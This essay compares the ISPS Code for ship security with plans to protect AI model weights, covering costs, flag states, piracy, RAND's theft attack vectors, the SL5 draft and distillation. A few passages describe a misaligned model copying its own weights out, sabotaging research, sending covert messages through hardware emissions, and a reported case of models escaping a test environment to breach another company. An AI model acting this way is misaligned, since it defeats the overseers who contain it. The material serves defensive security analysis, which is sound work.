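The main cost estimates date from the Code's early years. *Security in Maritime Transport* (OECD, 2003) estimated that ship operators would spend at least $1.3 billion initially and $730 million a year afterwards. In 2007 the UN Conference on Trade and Development surveyed ports and estimated that they had spent between $1.1 billion and $2.3 billion worldwide on initial compliance. It put their annual costs at $400 million to $900 million, or about 0.5% of what the world paid for sea freight.

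Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the Code prevented. In 2002 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran a war game in which terrorists hid radioactive bombs in shipping containers, and estimated the loss to the American economy at $58 billion. The two estimates of annual costs add up to between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion, so the Code would pay for itself if it prevented one such attack every 35 to 50 years. The comparison is rough, because the Code has limited influence on what is inside a sealed container, but it shows that the answer depends almost entirely on how likely the Code is to prevent such an attack, which nobody knows.

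### Copied plans and busy crews

A common complaint about the Code is that it produces paperwork. A company can buy a standard plan, change the ship's name and fill in the drill records every three months. The Bahamas warned shipowners about "paper compliance" more than twenty years after the Code took effect, which suggests that this still happens.

Inspectors do look beyond the paperwork, though. IIMS's *USCG PSC Annual Report 2024*, a summary by a marine surveyors' institute, lists 16 security deficiencies serious enough to justify detention. Several concerned access to the ship, and others concerned the security officer's competence or the crew's ability to conduct a proper drill. Since 2006, American law has also required at least one unannounced inspection of each port facility every year, which makes it harder to prepare for them. Some copying is also harmless, such as sharing a reporting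 procedure across a fleet. But port inspectors are still poorly placed to notice a weak plan that the crew carry out well.

Another criticism is that the Code added work for crews who were already overworked. They have to watch the gangway, search stores, hold drills and keep records, often during a short port call when they are also handling cargo. The ship security officer usually has another job on board, often as chief officer. In late 2004, just after the Code took effect, European inspectors ran a campaign on living and working conditions, and the Paris MoU reported deficiencies related to working arrangements in almost half of the inspections. The Code may not have caused these deficiencies, but it added duties for crews whose hours were already a problem.

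The drafters foresaw this. Part B recommends that flag states take the additional workload into account when they decide how many crew a ship needs. Companies can also hire guards ashore while a ship is in port. Extra crew and guards cost money, however, and a flag state that requires larger crews may lose ships to one that doesn't.

### Uneven flag states

An open registry accepts ships whose owners have no real connection with the country. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run the largest ones. Critics worry that registries competing for fees will be reluctant to refuse a certificate.

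Inspection records only partly support this worry. The Paris MoU places flags on a white, grey or black list according to how often its members detained their ships over three years. The three largest open registries are all on the white list for 2023 to 2025. Inspectors detained 3.2% of the Marshall Islands ships they inspected, 4.4% of Liberian ships and 5.9% of Panamanian ships. At the bottom of the black list, the rates were 23% for Comoros, 29% for Tanzania and 32% for Cameroon.

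American figures also show that a country with a long maritime tradition may do worse than an open registry. In its report for 2023, the U.S. Coast Guard classed Italy and South Korea as high risk, with three-year detention ratios of 2.8% and 2.2%, while the ratio for the Marshall Islands was 0.5%. The Marshall Islands registry said it had qualified for the American quality-shipping programme for the 22nd year in a row (*Republic of the Marshall Islands Recognized for 22 Consecutive Years of QUALSHIP*, Maritime Professional, 2026). Neither of the other two giant registries qualified this time.

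These rankings count detentions for any reason, and most detentions are for safety problems. The rankings are a reasonable guide to how carefully a flag state supervises its ships, but only an indirect guide to the quality of those ships' security plans.

The private organizations that work for flag states vary too. Over the same three years, the Paris MoU held DNV responsible for 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections. It held the Bulgarian Register of Shipping responsible for 11 in 273, a rate almost thirty times as high. These figures again mostly concern safety, but several of these organizations also approve security plans.

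Fraudulent registration is a more serious problem than a lenient registry. In 2025 the Tokyo MOU disregarded 43 inspections when it assessed flags, because the ships were falsely using the flags of Aruba, Malawi or Sint Maarten. IMO had told its members in May that Sint Maarten has no international registry. No government is responsible for such a ship's certificate, so none has approved its security plan or can answer a port state's complaint. An inspector who sees the ship can discover the fraud, but the Paris MoU warns that some ships outside legitimate oversight sail through its members' coastal waters without entering a port.

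### Pirates, missiles and drones

The Code was poorly suited to piracy from the beginning. In September 2004, when IMO announced that ships and ports were close to full compliance, ICC's *IMB says security threats remain, despite new safety measures* (2004) welcomed the new rules but warned that many threats remained. The International Maritime Bureau (IMB), which counts pirate attacks worldwide, recorded 445 in 2003 and 239 in 2006, but Somali piracy brought the figure back to 445 in 2010.

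Somali pirates approached moving ships in fast boats and climbed aboard with ladders, often hundreds of miles from land. Under a ship's security plan, the crew was supposed to raise the alarm and lock the doors, but help could be a day or more away. Shipping organizations therefore wrote separate guidance, Best Management Practices, recommending razor wire, higher speeds and a fortified room for the crew. Governments sent warships, and many companies hired armed guards.

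Defenders of the Code can point out that it gave companies a way to adopt these measures. A company that sent a ship through the Gulf of Aden could reassess the risk, add the new precautions to the ship's security plan and train the crew in them. The silent alarm was also useful when pirates got aboard. Attacks off Somalia fell sharply after 2011, though it's impossible to say how much of this was due to ships' plans and how much to warships and guards.

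Missiles and drones are even further from the threats the drafters had in mind. In November 2023 Houthi fighters from Yemen landed a helicopter on the car carrier *Galaxy Leader* and seized the ship. Over the next two years the Houthis attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea, and had sunk four by July 2025. Identity checks at the gangway cannot stop a missile, and the most effective precaution open to a company was to send its ships around Africa, as many did.

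Blaming the plans for this would be unreasonable, since a merchant crew can't be expected to fight off an armed force. A security plan is useful against attackers the operator has some chance of keeping out, and governments have to protect against the rest.

### Extending the rules to computer networks

The Code's guidance mentioned computer networks but offered hardly any advice on protecting them. IMO addressed the subject again in June 2017 with resolution MSC.428(98). Eleven days later the NotPetya malware reached the Danish shipping company Maersk through Ukrainian accounting software, although Maersk does not seem to have been a target. The malware shut down booking systems and port terminals around the world and cost the company up to $300 million.

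The resolution put cyber risk under a different set of rules, the International Safety Management Code. Under that code, every shipping company has a set of procedures for operating its ships safely, called a safety management system, which the flag state or its delegate audits. The resolution encouraged governments to make sure these systems covered cyber risk by each company's first annual audit after 1 January 2021. It did not create a separate cybersecurity plan or require governments to approve one.

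This choice made practical sense. A navigation computer can fail because of an attack, a faulty update or an engineer's infected USB stick, and the crew need a way to keep sailing in every case. But an auditor of a safety management system mainly checks that the company has suitable procedures and follows them, which is a weaker check than having an outsider approve the specific defences for a given network.

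The U.S. Coast Guard went further in its rule *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System*, published on 17 January 2025 and effective from 16 July 2025. The rule applies to American-flagged ships, port facilities and offshore installations that already need a security plan. Foreign ships are exempt, but American officers may look at their cybersecurity during inspections, as they did in the 2023 campaign.

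As published, the rule has three main deadlines:

- since 16 July 2025, operators have had to report serious cyber incidents;
- by 12 January 2026, they had to train staff who use their computer systems;
- by 16 July 2027, they must appoint a cybersecurity officer, complete a cybersecurity assessment and submit a cybersecurity plan to the Coast Guard for approval.

The cybersecurity officer must be available to the Coast Guard at all hours. One person may serve several ships or facilities and may have other duties. The cybersecurity plan may be part of the existing security plan or a separate document, and approval lasts five years. Operators must hold two cybersecurity drills and one exercise each year.

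All of this follows the pattern of the ship security plan, so the Coast Guard evidently considered the procedure suitable for attacks over a network, but it had to write most of the content from scratch. The rule sets minimum measures such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), lists of approved hardware and software, separation between networks, secure logs and tested backups. These are considerably more specific than the mandatory requirements in Part A of the ISPS Code, probably because networks have more in common than ships do. Two ships may have different gangways but run the same software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that software can exploit it on both.

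Networks also change faster than ships. A fence that was adequate when the Coast Guard approved the plan will probably still be adequate three years later, but a server may become vulnerable overnight. The rule therefore requires the operator to carry out a new assessment every year and promptly repair flaws that attackers are known to be using. When it renews the plan, the operator must also arrange a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the systems. In practice the Coast Guard is approving a method for finding and fixing weaknesses, because a description of the network's defences would soon be out of date.

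The penetration test also deals with part of the measurement problem, because it gives the approver some evidence of whether the defences work. An operator can repeat the test on a network at little risk to anyone, while a mock assault on a ship could injure someone. But a test every five years is infrequent for a system that changes every week, and a team with a few weeks and a limited budget can't match a state intelligence agency.

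## How do threats to a ship differ from threats to model weights?

Almost every threat in the ISPS Code involves a person or an object getting onto a ship or close to it. A thief who wants model weights may work for a government, may never come near the building where they are stored, and only needs to copy them. Corrupt employees, tampered deliveries and explosives still threaten both ships and the buildings that hold weights.

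### What could happen to a ship

Under B/8.8, a ship security assessment should consider the people, activities, services and operations that it is important to protect. IMO lists the crew, passengers and visitors, the ability to navigate safely and respond to emergencies, the cargo, the stores, and the ship's own security equipment. B/8.9 then gives nine types of incident that an assessor may need to think about:

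- damage to the ship or a port facility, for example by explosives, arson or vandalism;
- hijacking of the ship or seizure of people on board;
- tampering with cargo, stores or essential equipment;
- unauthorized access, including by stowaways;
- smuggling of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction;
- use of the ship to carry attackers or their equipment;
- use of the ship itself as a weapon;
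- attacks from the water while the ship is at berth or at anchor;
- attacks at sea.

Some threats to a ship would hardly harm the ship itself. If smugglers hide a bomb in a container, the people in danger are mostly in the port or city where it arrives. A shipping company has only a limited commercial reason to spend money on preventing that, which is part of the case for requiring it to. The same argument applies to weights that could help someone make a biological weapon. IAPS expects AI companies to underinvest in security because they would not suffer all the harm from a breach.

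The Code's list describes incidents but includes very little about who might cause them. It does not grade attackers by skill or budget, and in practice attackers have not needed much of either. The bombers of the *Limburg* used a small boat full of explosives, but they had to bring it up to the hull, where a lookout had some chance of seeing it.

### How a thief could reach the weights

RAND took the opposite approach and started from the attacker's methods. It sorted 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get closer to a model's weights, into nine categories. RAND included a vector only if there was evidence of real-world use, testimony from several experts about unpublished cases, or support from most of the experts who commented on it. RAND considered only theft, so it left out methods such as poisoning a model's training data.

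The last column of the table is an inference from the Code's guidance, since RAND made no comparison with ships.

| Category | Vectors | Examples | Nearest equivalent on a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the company has not updated, or one its maker does not know about | Tampering with essential equipment |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password; guessing passwords | Boarding with someone else's identity card |
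| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws or deliberate backdoors in encryption and login software | A lock that opens with the wrong key |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A less protected copy of the weights; a wrongly configured server | An unwatched ladder or door |
| AI-specific methods | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; prompts that make a system run code | None |
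| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; picking up signals that hardware gives off | Spying on the ship from nearby |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planting a device; breaking in with weapons; military takeover | Boarding or hijacking |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampered equipment or code; suppliers with access to information | Tampered cargo or stores |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting a spy hired | A corrupt sailor or dockworker |

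Physical access has more attack vectors than any other category, so a site's security plan would still need the guards and locked doors that take up much of a ship's plan. But a guard could not notice many of the 31 vectors in the other categories.

RAND's experts also estimated how likely each of five attacker classes would be to succeed with each vector in a single operation against an ordinary technology company with only basic security. They judged eight vectors likely infeasible for the three weaker classes, which run from hobbyists to crime syndicates and insiders, but feasible for at least one of the two stronger classes. A site that only has to keep out criminals could therefore leave those eight out of its plan. Other methods are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

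RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so a high score does not mean that the attacker gets them. A real theft would probably combine several vectors. For example, a thief might trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to enter the company's network, exploit a software flaw to gain wider access, and then find a poorly protected copy of the model. The defenders can stop this at any step, but the thief can try a different combination.

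The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their opinions varied much more on physical access, supply chains, spies and unusual ways of tapping into networks. RAND notes that these methods attract less academic research, or that fewer attackers use them. These methods also most resemble threats to ships, so people who have spent years assessing ports and ships might have something useful to add. Most experts agreed that nobody really knows how feasible the AI-specific methods are.

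The scores may well be too low for the strongest attackers. Experts can only score methods they know about, and many of RAND's national security interviewees said the public never hears about the vast majority of top-level state attacks. RAND also assumed the attacker was a foreign state working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights if its own government were willing to use its powers against it.

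### The strongest attacker

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that brings together security engineers from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They can work for years, spend up to $1 billion, and use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades.

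One operation against an AI company could cost more than the $730 million a year that the OECD expected all the world's ship operators to spend on complying with the ISPS Code.

The draft's main example is a company that is close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that models that can do this could improve AI very quickly, with large economic and geopolitical effects. Rival states would therefore have strong reasons to acquire the models or to stop someone else from having them, which may explain why a government would spend so much on one theft. For this reason, the draft covers integrity (nobody has altered the model) and availability (its owner can still use it) as well as secrecy. Besides the weights, it covers the company's research and software, the data that goes into a model, and the model's output.

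The shipping industry leaves defence against armed forces to governments, but it is much less clear which attackers an AI site should handle without government help. The task force is aiming for a level of protection that some of RAND's experts thought impossible. A site plan would at least have to state which class of attacker the site should withstand, because measures that stop a crime syndicate may do little against a thousand specialists. None of the eighteen items in a ship's plan states this.

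| | Ship | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | People, safe navigation, cargo, the ship and the ports it visits | The secrecy of the weights, and also their integrity and availability |
| From whom | Mainly terrorists, pirates, smugglers and stowaways | Anyone from hobbyists to intelligence agencies, and possibly the model itself |
| Main routes | Gangways, the hull, cargo and stores | Networks, stolen passwords, suppliers, employees and the building |
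| What failure looks like | An explosion, a hijacking, or a discovery during a search | Often nothing at the time |
| What the owner can do afterwards | Rescue people, repair the ship or get it back | Find out how it happened and protect the next model |

### What copying changes

When hijackers seize a ship, its owner usually knows within hours. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the company finds out only if it notices the intruder or the transfer. IAPS describes three ways to move the weights out of a data centre: the main network, the separate network that technicians use to manage the machines, and hidden channels. It adds that hacking groups backed by the Chinese state have stayed undetected inside critical American networks for months or even years.

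A ship's security plan mostly covers how the crew should respond to something they have noticed, although some crimes at sea go undetected. A captain may never learn that a container held drugs, for example. At an AI site, a year with no detected incidents could mean that nobody tried to steal the weights, that the defences worked, or that a theft went undetected. The site's plan would therefore have to include regular searches for signs of earlier intrusions, and whoever judges the plan could not treat a lack of detected incidents as evidence that it works.

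A company can't get stolen weights back. Somali pirates usually released a ship and its crew once the owner had paid a ransom, but a company that pays a ransom for stolen weights gets only a promise that the thief has deleted every copy. Unless the weights are encrypted and the thief has no key, the loss is permanent. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a thief could also remove a model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version at scale.

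A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, so a company that detects a theft late may still have most of its lead. The danger to the public lasts longer, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so when it is out of date. Prevention therefore matters more for model weights than for most property, and the response part of the plan can achieve less unless the theft is detected during the transfer.

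Working from a distance also lets a thief make more attempts. Someone who tries to climb a ship's mooring line may drown or go to prison, and gets few chances to try again, while a hacker in another country risks very little and can keep trying. RAND notes that its scores apply to a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64%. Intelligence agencies can also reuse existing tools, so another attack may cost them far less than the first.

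Finally, the same weights may be stored in several buildings. A company that loses one of five sister ships still has the other four, but a theft from any one of five AI sites holding the same weights exposes the model completely. A thief therefore has reason to target the least protected site. The SL5 draft allows a protected network to extend over several facilities, including remote offices, but requires all of them to meet the full standard.

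The Code lets a flag state judge each ship's plan almost entirely on its own, because a weak plan on one ship does little to endanger another. This limits the Code as a template for securing model weights, because an approver who looked at only one AI site could find excellent defences there and miss a badly protected copy at another. At a minimum, each site plan would need to state where else the company keeps the same weights.

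### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. By then, intruders had broken into systems at leading technology companies, including Microsoft's email. The report also notes that some AI developers have promised to protect their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security.

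This does not contradict RAND's count of one or two irreversible leaks by 2024. RAND was referring to Meta's LLaMA, which leaked online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the weights seem to have come from someone who was supposed to have them, so better protection of the developer's buildings would not have helped.

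The closest case since then happened at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, it reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). Five weeks later the company corrected this. The investigation found that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts (Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*).

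*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) also describes a second breach. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and the next day they used that access to reach the machines. Investigators attributed the first breach to a known criminal group that was after money.

Fireworks hosts models for other companies, and there is no indication that the intruders reached a finished frontier model. No frontier developer appears to have confirmed a theft by early December 2026 either, so the finding from a year earlier still seems to hold. But the incident shows that a company may be slow to learn what it has lost, even after finding the intruder and hiring specialists, and that intruders can get in through a supplier's building.

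The public record is a poor guide to how often theft happens, because a company may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. IAPS found that most AI companies have no duty to report security incidents, and cites the example of OpenAI, which did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it had concluded that the attacker was acting alone. A ship security plan, by contrast, must include procedures for reporting incidents.

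### The model as an insider

Unlike even dangerous cargo on a ship, an AI model might try to escape. The SL5 draft covers the risk that a model whose goals differ from its developer's, or one that an attacker has compromised, could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the site. Thiergart and colleagues class this as a distinct form of insider threat. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI attributed a breach at another AI company to models that had escaped a closed test environment.

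The draft does not yet include measures specifically for this threat, though it expects later versions to address it more directly. It argues that the defences against a hostile state substantially overlap with those against a misaligned model. This is plausible for some defences, such as a limit on how much data can leave the building, which works the same way whether a spy or a model is sending the data.

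Other defences against insiders depend on the insider being a person. A company can check someone's background, interview their references, and threaten them with prison. None of this has an obvious equivalent for a model. Companies also often require two people to approve a dangerous action, on the assumption that they are unlikely to be colluding. That assumption no longer holds if the company replaces both of them with copies of the same model. The risk is greatest at a company that is automating its research, which is the kind of company the draft was written for.

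The ISPS Code offers little help against a model that tries to copy its own weights off the site. Its closest category is the stowaway, who is also on board and wants to leave unnoticed. Unlike a stowaway, however, a model may have a job, such as writing the site's software.

### Where the threats overlap

Insiders are a concern for both ships and model weights. A ship's assessors already have to consider people with a legitimate reason to be aboard. RAND's experts disagreed on many points, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve a large effort. Both kinds of security plan have to deal with people who misuse authorized access, so the Code's attention to crew, contractors and visitors should carry over well.

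Deliveries are another shared weakness. A ship takes on cargo and stores from people its crew has never met, and an AI site takes in chips, cables, cooling equipment and software. IAPS warns that an attacker could tamper with hardware before anyone installs it. The SL5 draft extends this concern to training data, which may contain material designed to corrupt a model or create a backdoor. The draft would keep all outside data in a separate area until both software and people have checked it. A ship's crew can search a box of stores with reasonable confidence, but according to the draft, nobody can yet reliably detect malicious data from a sophisticated attacker.

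Sabotage matters at AI sites too, though the weights, the most valuable item there, are unusually easy to replace. A company can restore deleted weights from a backup, but it can't do that with a hall full of AI chips or the power supply that runs them. Subtle changes to a model may be worse than destruction, because the company could go on using the altered model.

On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf, damaging buildings and cutting power. Amazon said that two data centres in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone had landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. It cited the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, as calling this the first confirmed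 military attack on a major cloud provider. Iran confirmed that the cloud facilities were its target.

The effects spread well beyond Amazon, and Kahn (2026) described outages in banking and payments. The damaged facilities were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). These were general cloud sites, and the reports do not suggest that Iran was after model weights. But an AI site is also large, immobile and easy to find on a map, whereas a ship can avoid a dangerous area by taking another route, such as sailing around Africa.

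The Emirates had been planning a much larger AI campus near Abu Dhabi, with a capacity of 5 gigawatts. In September, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the government was quietly changing the project because of the war. The government now intends to build a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one ten-square-mile campus, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

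Spreading out across several sites makes sense if the threat is a missile, but it may increase the risk of theft, since every extra site that holds the weights is another place to steal them from. A company could reduce this problem by keeping the weights at only some of its sites and using the others for different work. Shipping has no real equivalent of this tradeoff, because nobody can keep a spare copy of a ship. Whoever writes a site plan would have to decide which danger matters more at that location.

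### Losses that no site plan prevents

A competitor can also gain much of a model's capability without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model only imitates the original, but it may be good enough to save the developer a great deal of time and money. RAND counts distillation among its 38 attack vectors, although the attacker uses the same public service as every other customer.

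In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, in millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said that Moonshot had used large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

The companies allegedly went through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of go-betweens known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions that their employers had bought in bulk. According to the agencies, distillation was central to these companies' development work and made it significantly faster and cheaper.

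None of this required anyone to enter a building or break into a protected network, so even a perfect site plan would not have stopped it. The agencies therefore recommend that the people who run the public service look for unusual accounts and patterns of use, subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with other companies. The only measure at the site that would help is to withhold the model from the public, which a company might do with its most dangerous models but not with the ones it sells.

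Research insights are also hard to keep inside a building, and a competitor that learns a better way to train models may not need the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors for these insights, six more than RAND had found for weights. Some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and a visitor may be able to read one off a screen. They also exist in documents, messages and employees' memories, so securing a single file doesn't protect them.

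A site plan can help in small ways, for instance by keeping visitors away from screens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge up so that few employees know a complete method. At their two highest levels of protection, companies might also need to restrict remote work, travel and communication. These restrictions would cover employees' lives outside the building, where a site plan has no force. An engineer who changes jobs will also still remember how the training worked.

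## How would restricted areas and searches work at an AI site?

A ship security plan marks off the parts of the ship that only certain people may enter, and sets out how the crew will check the people, cargo and stores that come aboard. An AI site would need rules on the same subjects, and the SL5 draft standard already has a version of most of them. The main difference is that a ship's crew mostly look for dangerous things coming in, while the staff of an AI site must also stop the weights from going out.

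### Which areas to restrict

Under B/9.18, the plan should identify each restricted area and state its extent, when the restriction applies, and how the crew control entry and activity inside. Signs should make clear that anyone there without permission is breaching security. IMO's suggested areas include the bridge, the engine room, the cargo holds and the rooms that contain security equipment. They also include places from which an intruder could harm people elsewhere on the ship, such as the ventilation plant and the access points to the drinking-water tanks. The company security officer can add any other space that the assessment shows to need protection. At ISPS level 1, the company chooses the measures, which may include locking the entrances, watching the area on camera, patrolling it or installing intrusion alarms.

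Thiergart and colleagues call the restricted areas of an SL5 site Red Zones. Any equipment with a network path to protected information has to be in a Red Zone, and an area with no such path is a Black Zone. A meeting room with one connected terminal would therefore have to be a Red Zone, while a storeroom next to the servers could be a Black Zone if it had no connections.

Red Zones follow the American intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where staff handle highly classified material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with enough soundproofing to prevent eavesdropping and no gaps around pipes or ducts. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and impossible to open. Computers give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies slightly with what they are doing. A spy may be able to work out secrets from either,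 so builders must shield the zone against radio signals and condition its power supply. All equipment must use cables, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.

The weight enclave, where systems have direct access to the weights, has further protection. Its racks need their own shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power. In the draft, this shielding is meant to stop both spies with antennas and an advanced model that deliberately varies its hardware's emissions to send messages. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in the enclave, and engineers may not write and run code there interactively. Each enclave must fit within one building, and enclaves in different buildings may not have a direct network connection.

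A site plan could use the headings in B/9.18 almost unchanged. The times when a restriction applies would matter less than on a ship, because the weights need protection at all hours. Controlling what people do inside would matter more, since someone with permission to be there could do the most damage. The plan would have to show each restricted area on a network diagram as well as a floor plan. IMO's attention to ventilation and drinking water is also useful, because an attacker could stop a training cluster by damaging the cooling plant without going near a chip. The SL5 draft leaves open how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones might share.

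The Code gives no guidance on construction details such as wall thickness. The SL5 draft does, but it doesn't specify whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, options that would differ greatly in cost. Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with AI companies, according to a profile by MATS, a research training programme, so practical experience with these rules is still limited.

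### Doors, escorts and alarms

The crew may check the identity of everyone who wants to board and confirm their reason for visiting, for example from a ticket or work order. The crew should refuse entry to anyone who can't or won't explain who they are and why they have come, and report the attempt to the security officers and the authorities. Under B/9.11, the plan should describe an identification system, which may have permanent passes for the crew and temporary ones for visitors. Abuse of the system should lead to disciplinary action.

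At an SL5 site, everyone would enter and leave a Red Zone through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, so that the inner door stays shut until the outer one has closed. Sensors would detect anyone trying to follow an authorized person through, and each person would need at least two proofs of identity. Only staff with the highest of the draft's five clearances could go in without an escort, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Someone with that clearance would have to escort everyone else, including a supplier's repair technicians, for the whole visit and log everything they did.

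Identity checks carry over directly. The two-person rule has no counterpart in the Code's guidance on restricted areas, presumably because a cargo ship with a crew of twenty, some of them asleep, can't spare two people whenever someone enters the engine room. A company that spends billions of dollars on an AI site can afford the extra staff, but the rule would still be a burden, because something probably breaks every day in a hall with tens of thousands of chips, and each repair would occupy at least two people. A well-designed site would reduce visits, for example by keeping spare machines running so that technicians can replace several faulty ones at once.

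The draft is also more specific about alarms. B/9.43 specifies only that an intrusion alarm should go off somewhere that people continuously attend or monitor. The rules for Red Zones set a response time of 15 minutes if staff lock protected material in approved containers whenever the room is empty, and 5 minutes if they don't. Staff can't lock a running server in a container, so the 5-minute limit would presumably apply to the machine halls. Many data centres are too far from a police station for officers to arrive that quickly, so they would need guards on the premises.

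A fixed response time improves on the ship rule because an inspector can test it by setting off the alarm and timing the response. But five minutes is long enough for an intruder to pull a storage drive out of a rack, so a site plan should not depend on the alarm alone. The guards might catch the intruder at the vestibule on the way out, and encryption would make the drive useless to anyone without the key.

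### Searching people, and vetting them

At ISPS level 1, everyone who wants to board a ship should be liable to search (B/9.15). The plan specifies the frequency of searches, including random ones, and the flag state should specifically approve that frequency. IMO suggests that port staff may be the best people to carry out the searches. Crew members should not have to search each other or each other's belongings without clear security grounds, and every search must respect the person's human rights and dignity. The Code's preamble adds that nobody may interpret the Code in a way that conflicts with maritime workers' fundamental rights.

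IMO gives no reason for the rule on searching colleagues, but a plausible one is that twenty people who live together for months have to trust one another. A junior sailor would also find it hard to search the chief officer properly.

The SL5 draft emphasizes choosing and watching people much more than searching them. It would give every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone would fill in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one the American government uses for security clearances. At the two highest levels, investigators would also interview candidates and their references. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and sooner if someone changed jobs or monitoring turned up something worrying.

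Employees' obligations would also increase with their access. From the third level up, they would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they would also have to tell the company about their travel, and weight custodians would accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Monitoring would range from periodic criminal record checks to close observation of how custodians use the most sensitive systems. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, would have to approve critical operations on the weights.

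These measures are meant to catch someone who is entitled to be in the building, which is hard even for organizations with long experience. PNNL's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a report on nuclear facilities by an American national laboratory, describes insider threats as subtle and adaptive and notes that there is little data to learn from. A private company also can't see police intelligence or classified files. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5 and think companies may need the government's help.

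The American government has started to offer help with vetting staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include such help. It may come with conditions. According to the same article, officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. The SL5 draft does not yet specify how companies should screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard.

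Privacy law also limits what a company may do. The draft lists as unresolved whether its monitoring is feasible in Illinois and in California, where many AI companies have their headquarters. California's privacy statute, reproduced in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2025), requires a business to inform people when or before it collects their personal information. The law firm Benesch notes that California treats the contents of mail, email and text messages as sensitive data unless the business is the intended recipient. Illinois has a separate law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, which would affect a company that wanted to use them at its vestibules.

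Monitoring is still possible under these laws. The draft would have staff sign an acknowledgement that the company monitors them, which may satisfy a duty to give notice. Reading someone's private messages on a work laptop would be harder to justify. A site in California might therefore need a different plan from an identical site in Texas that faced the same attackers.

Searches are less useful at an AI site because they find objects, while a corrupt weight custodian is dangerous mainly because of their access to the system. The safeguards around searches would transfer better. A flag state approves how often a crew may search people, and whoever approves a site plan could likewise approve how closely the company monitors its employees. That would give staff some protection from excessive surveillance and stop the company from quietly reducing the monitoring to save money. The rule about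 searching colleagues suggests that a separate team should do the monitoring, so that engineers don't have to spy on the people they work with.

### Deliveries of equipment

Under B/9.25, a ship's cargo measures are intended to prevent tampering and keep out cargo that is not meant for the ship. The crew may check that each load matches its documents and that nobody has broken the seals. They can look inside or use scanners or dogs. The rules for stores, such as food and spare parts, are stricter in that the crew should not accept anything the ship did not order. The crew should also inspect each delivery, check that the packaging is intact and stow everything securely and immediately.

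All of this would make sense at an AI site's loading dock. If a thief swapped a box of network cards for altered ones in transit from the factory, a broken seal or a serial number that isn't on the order might reveal the swap. These checks are cheap, and a guard can learn them in a day.

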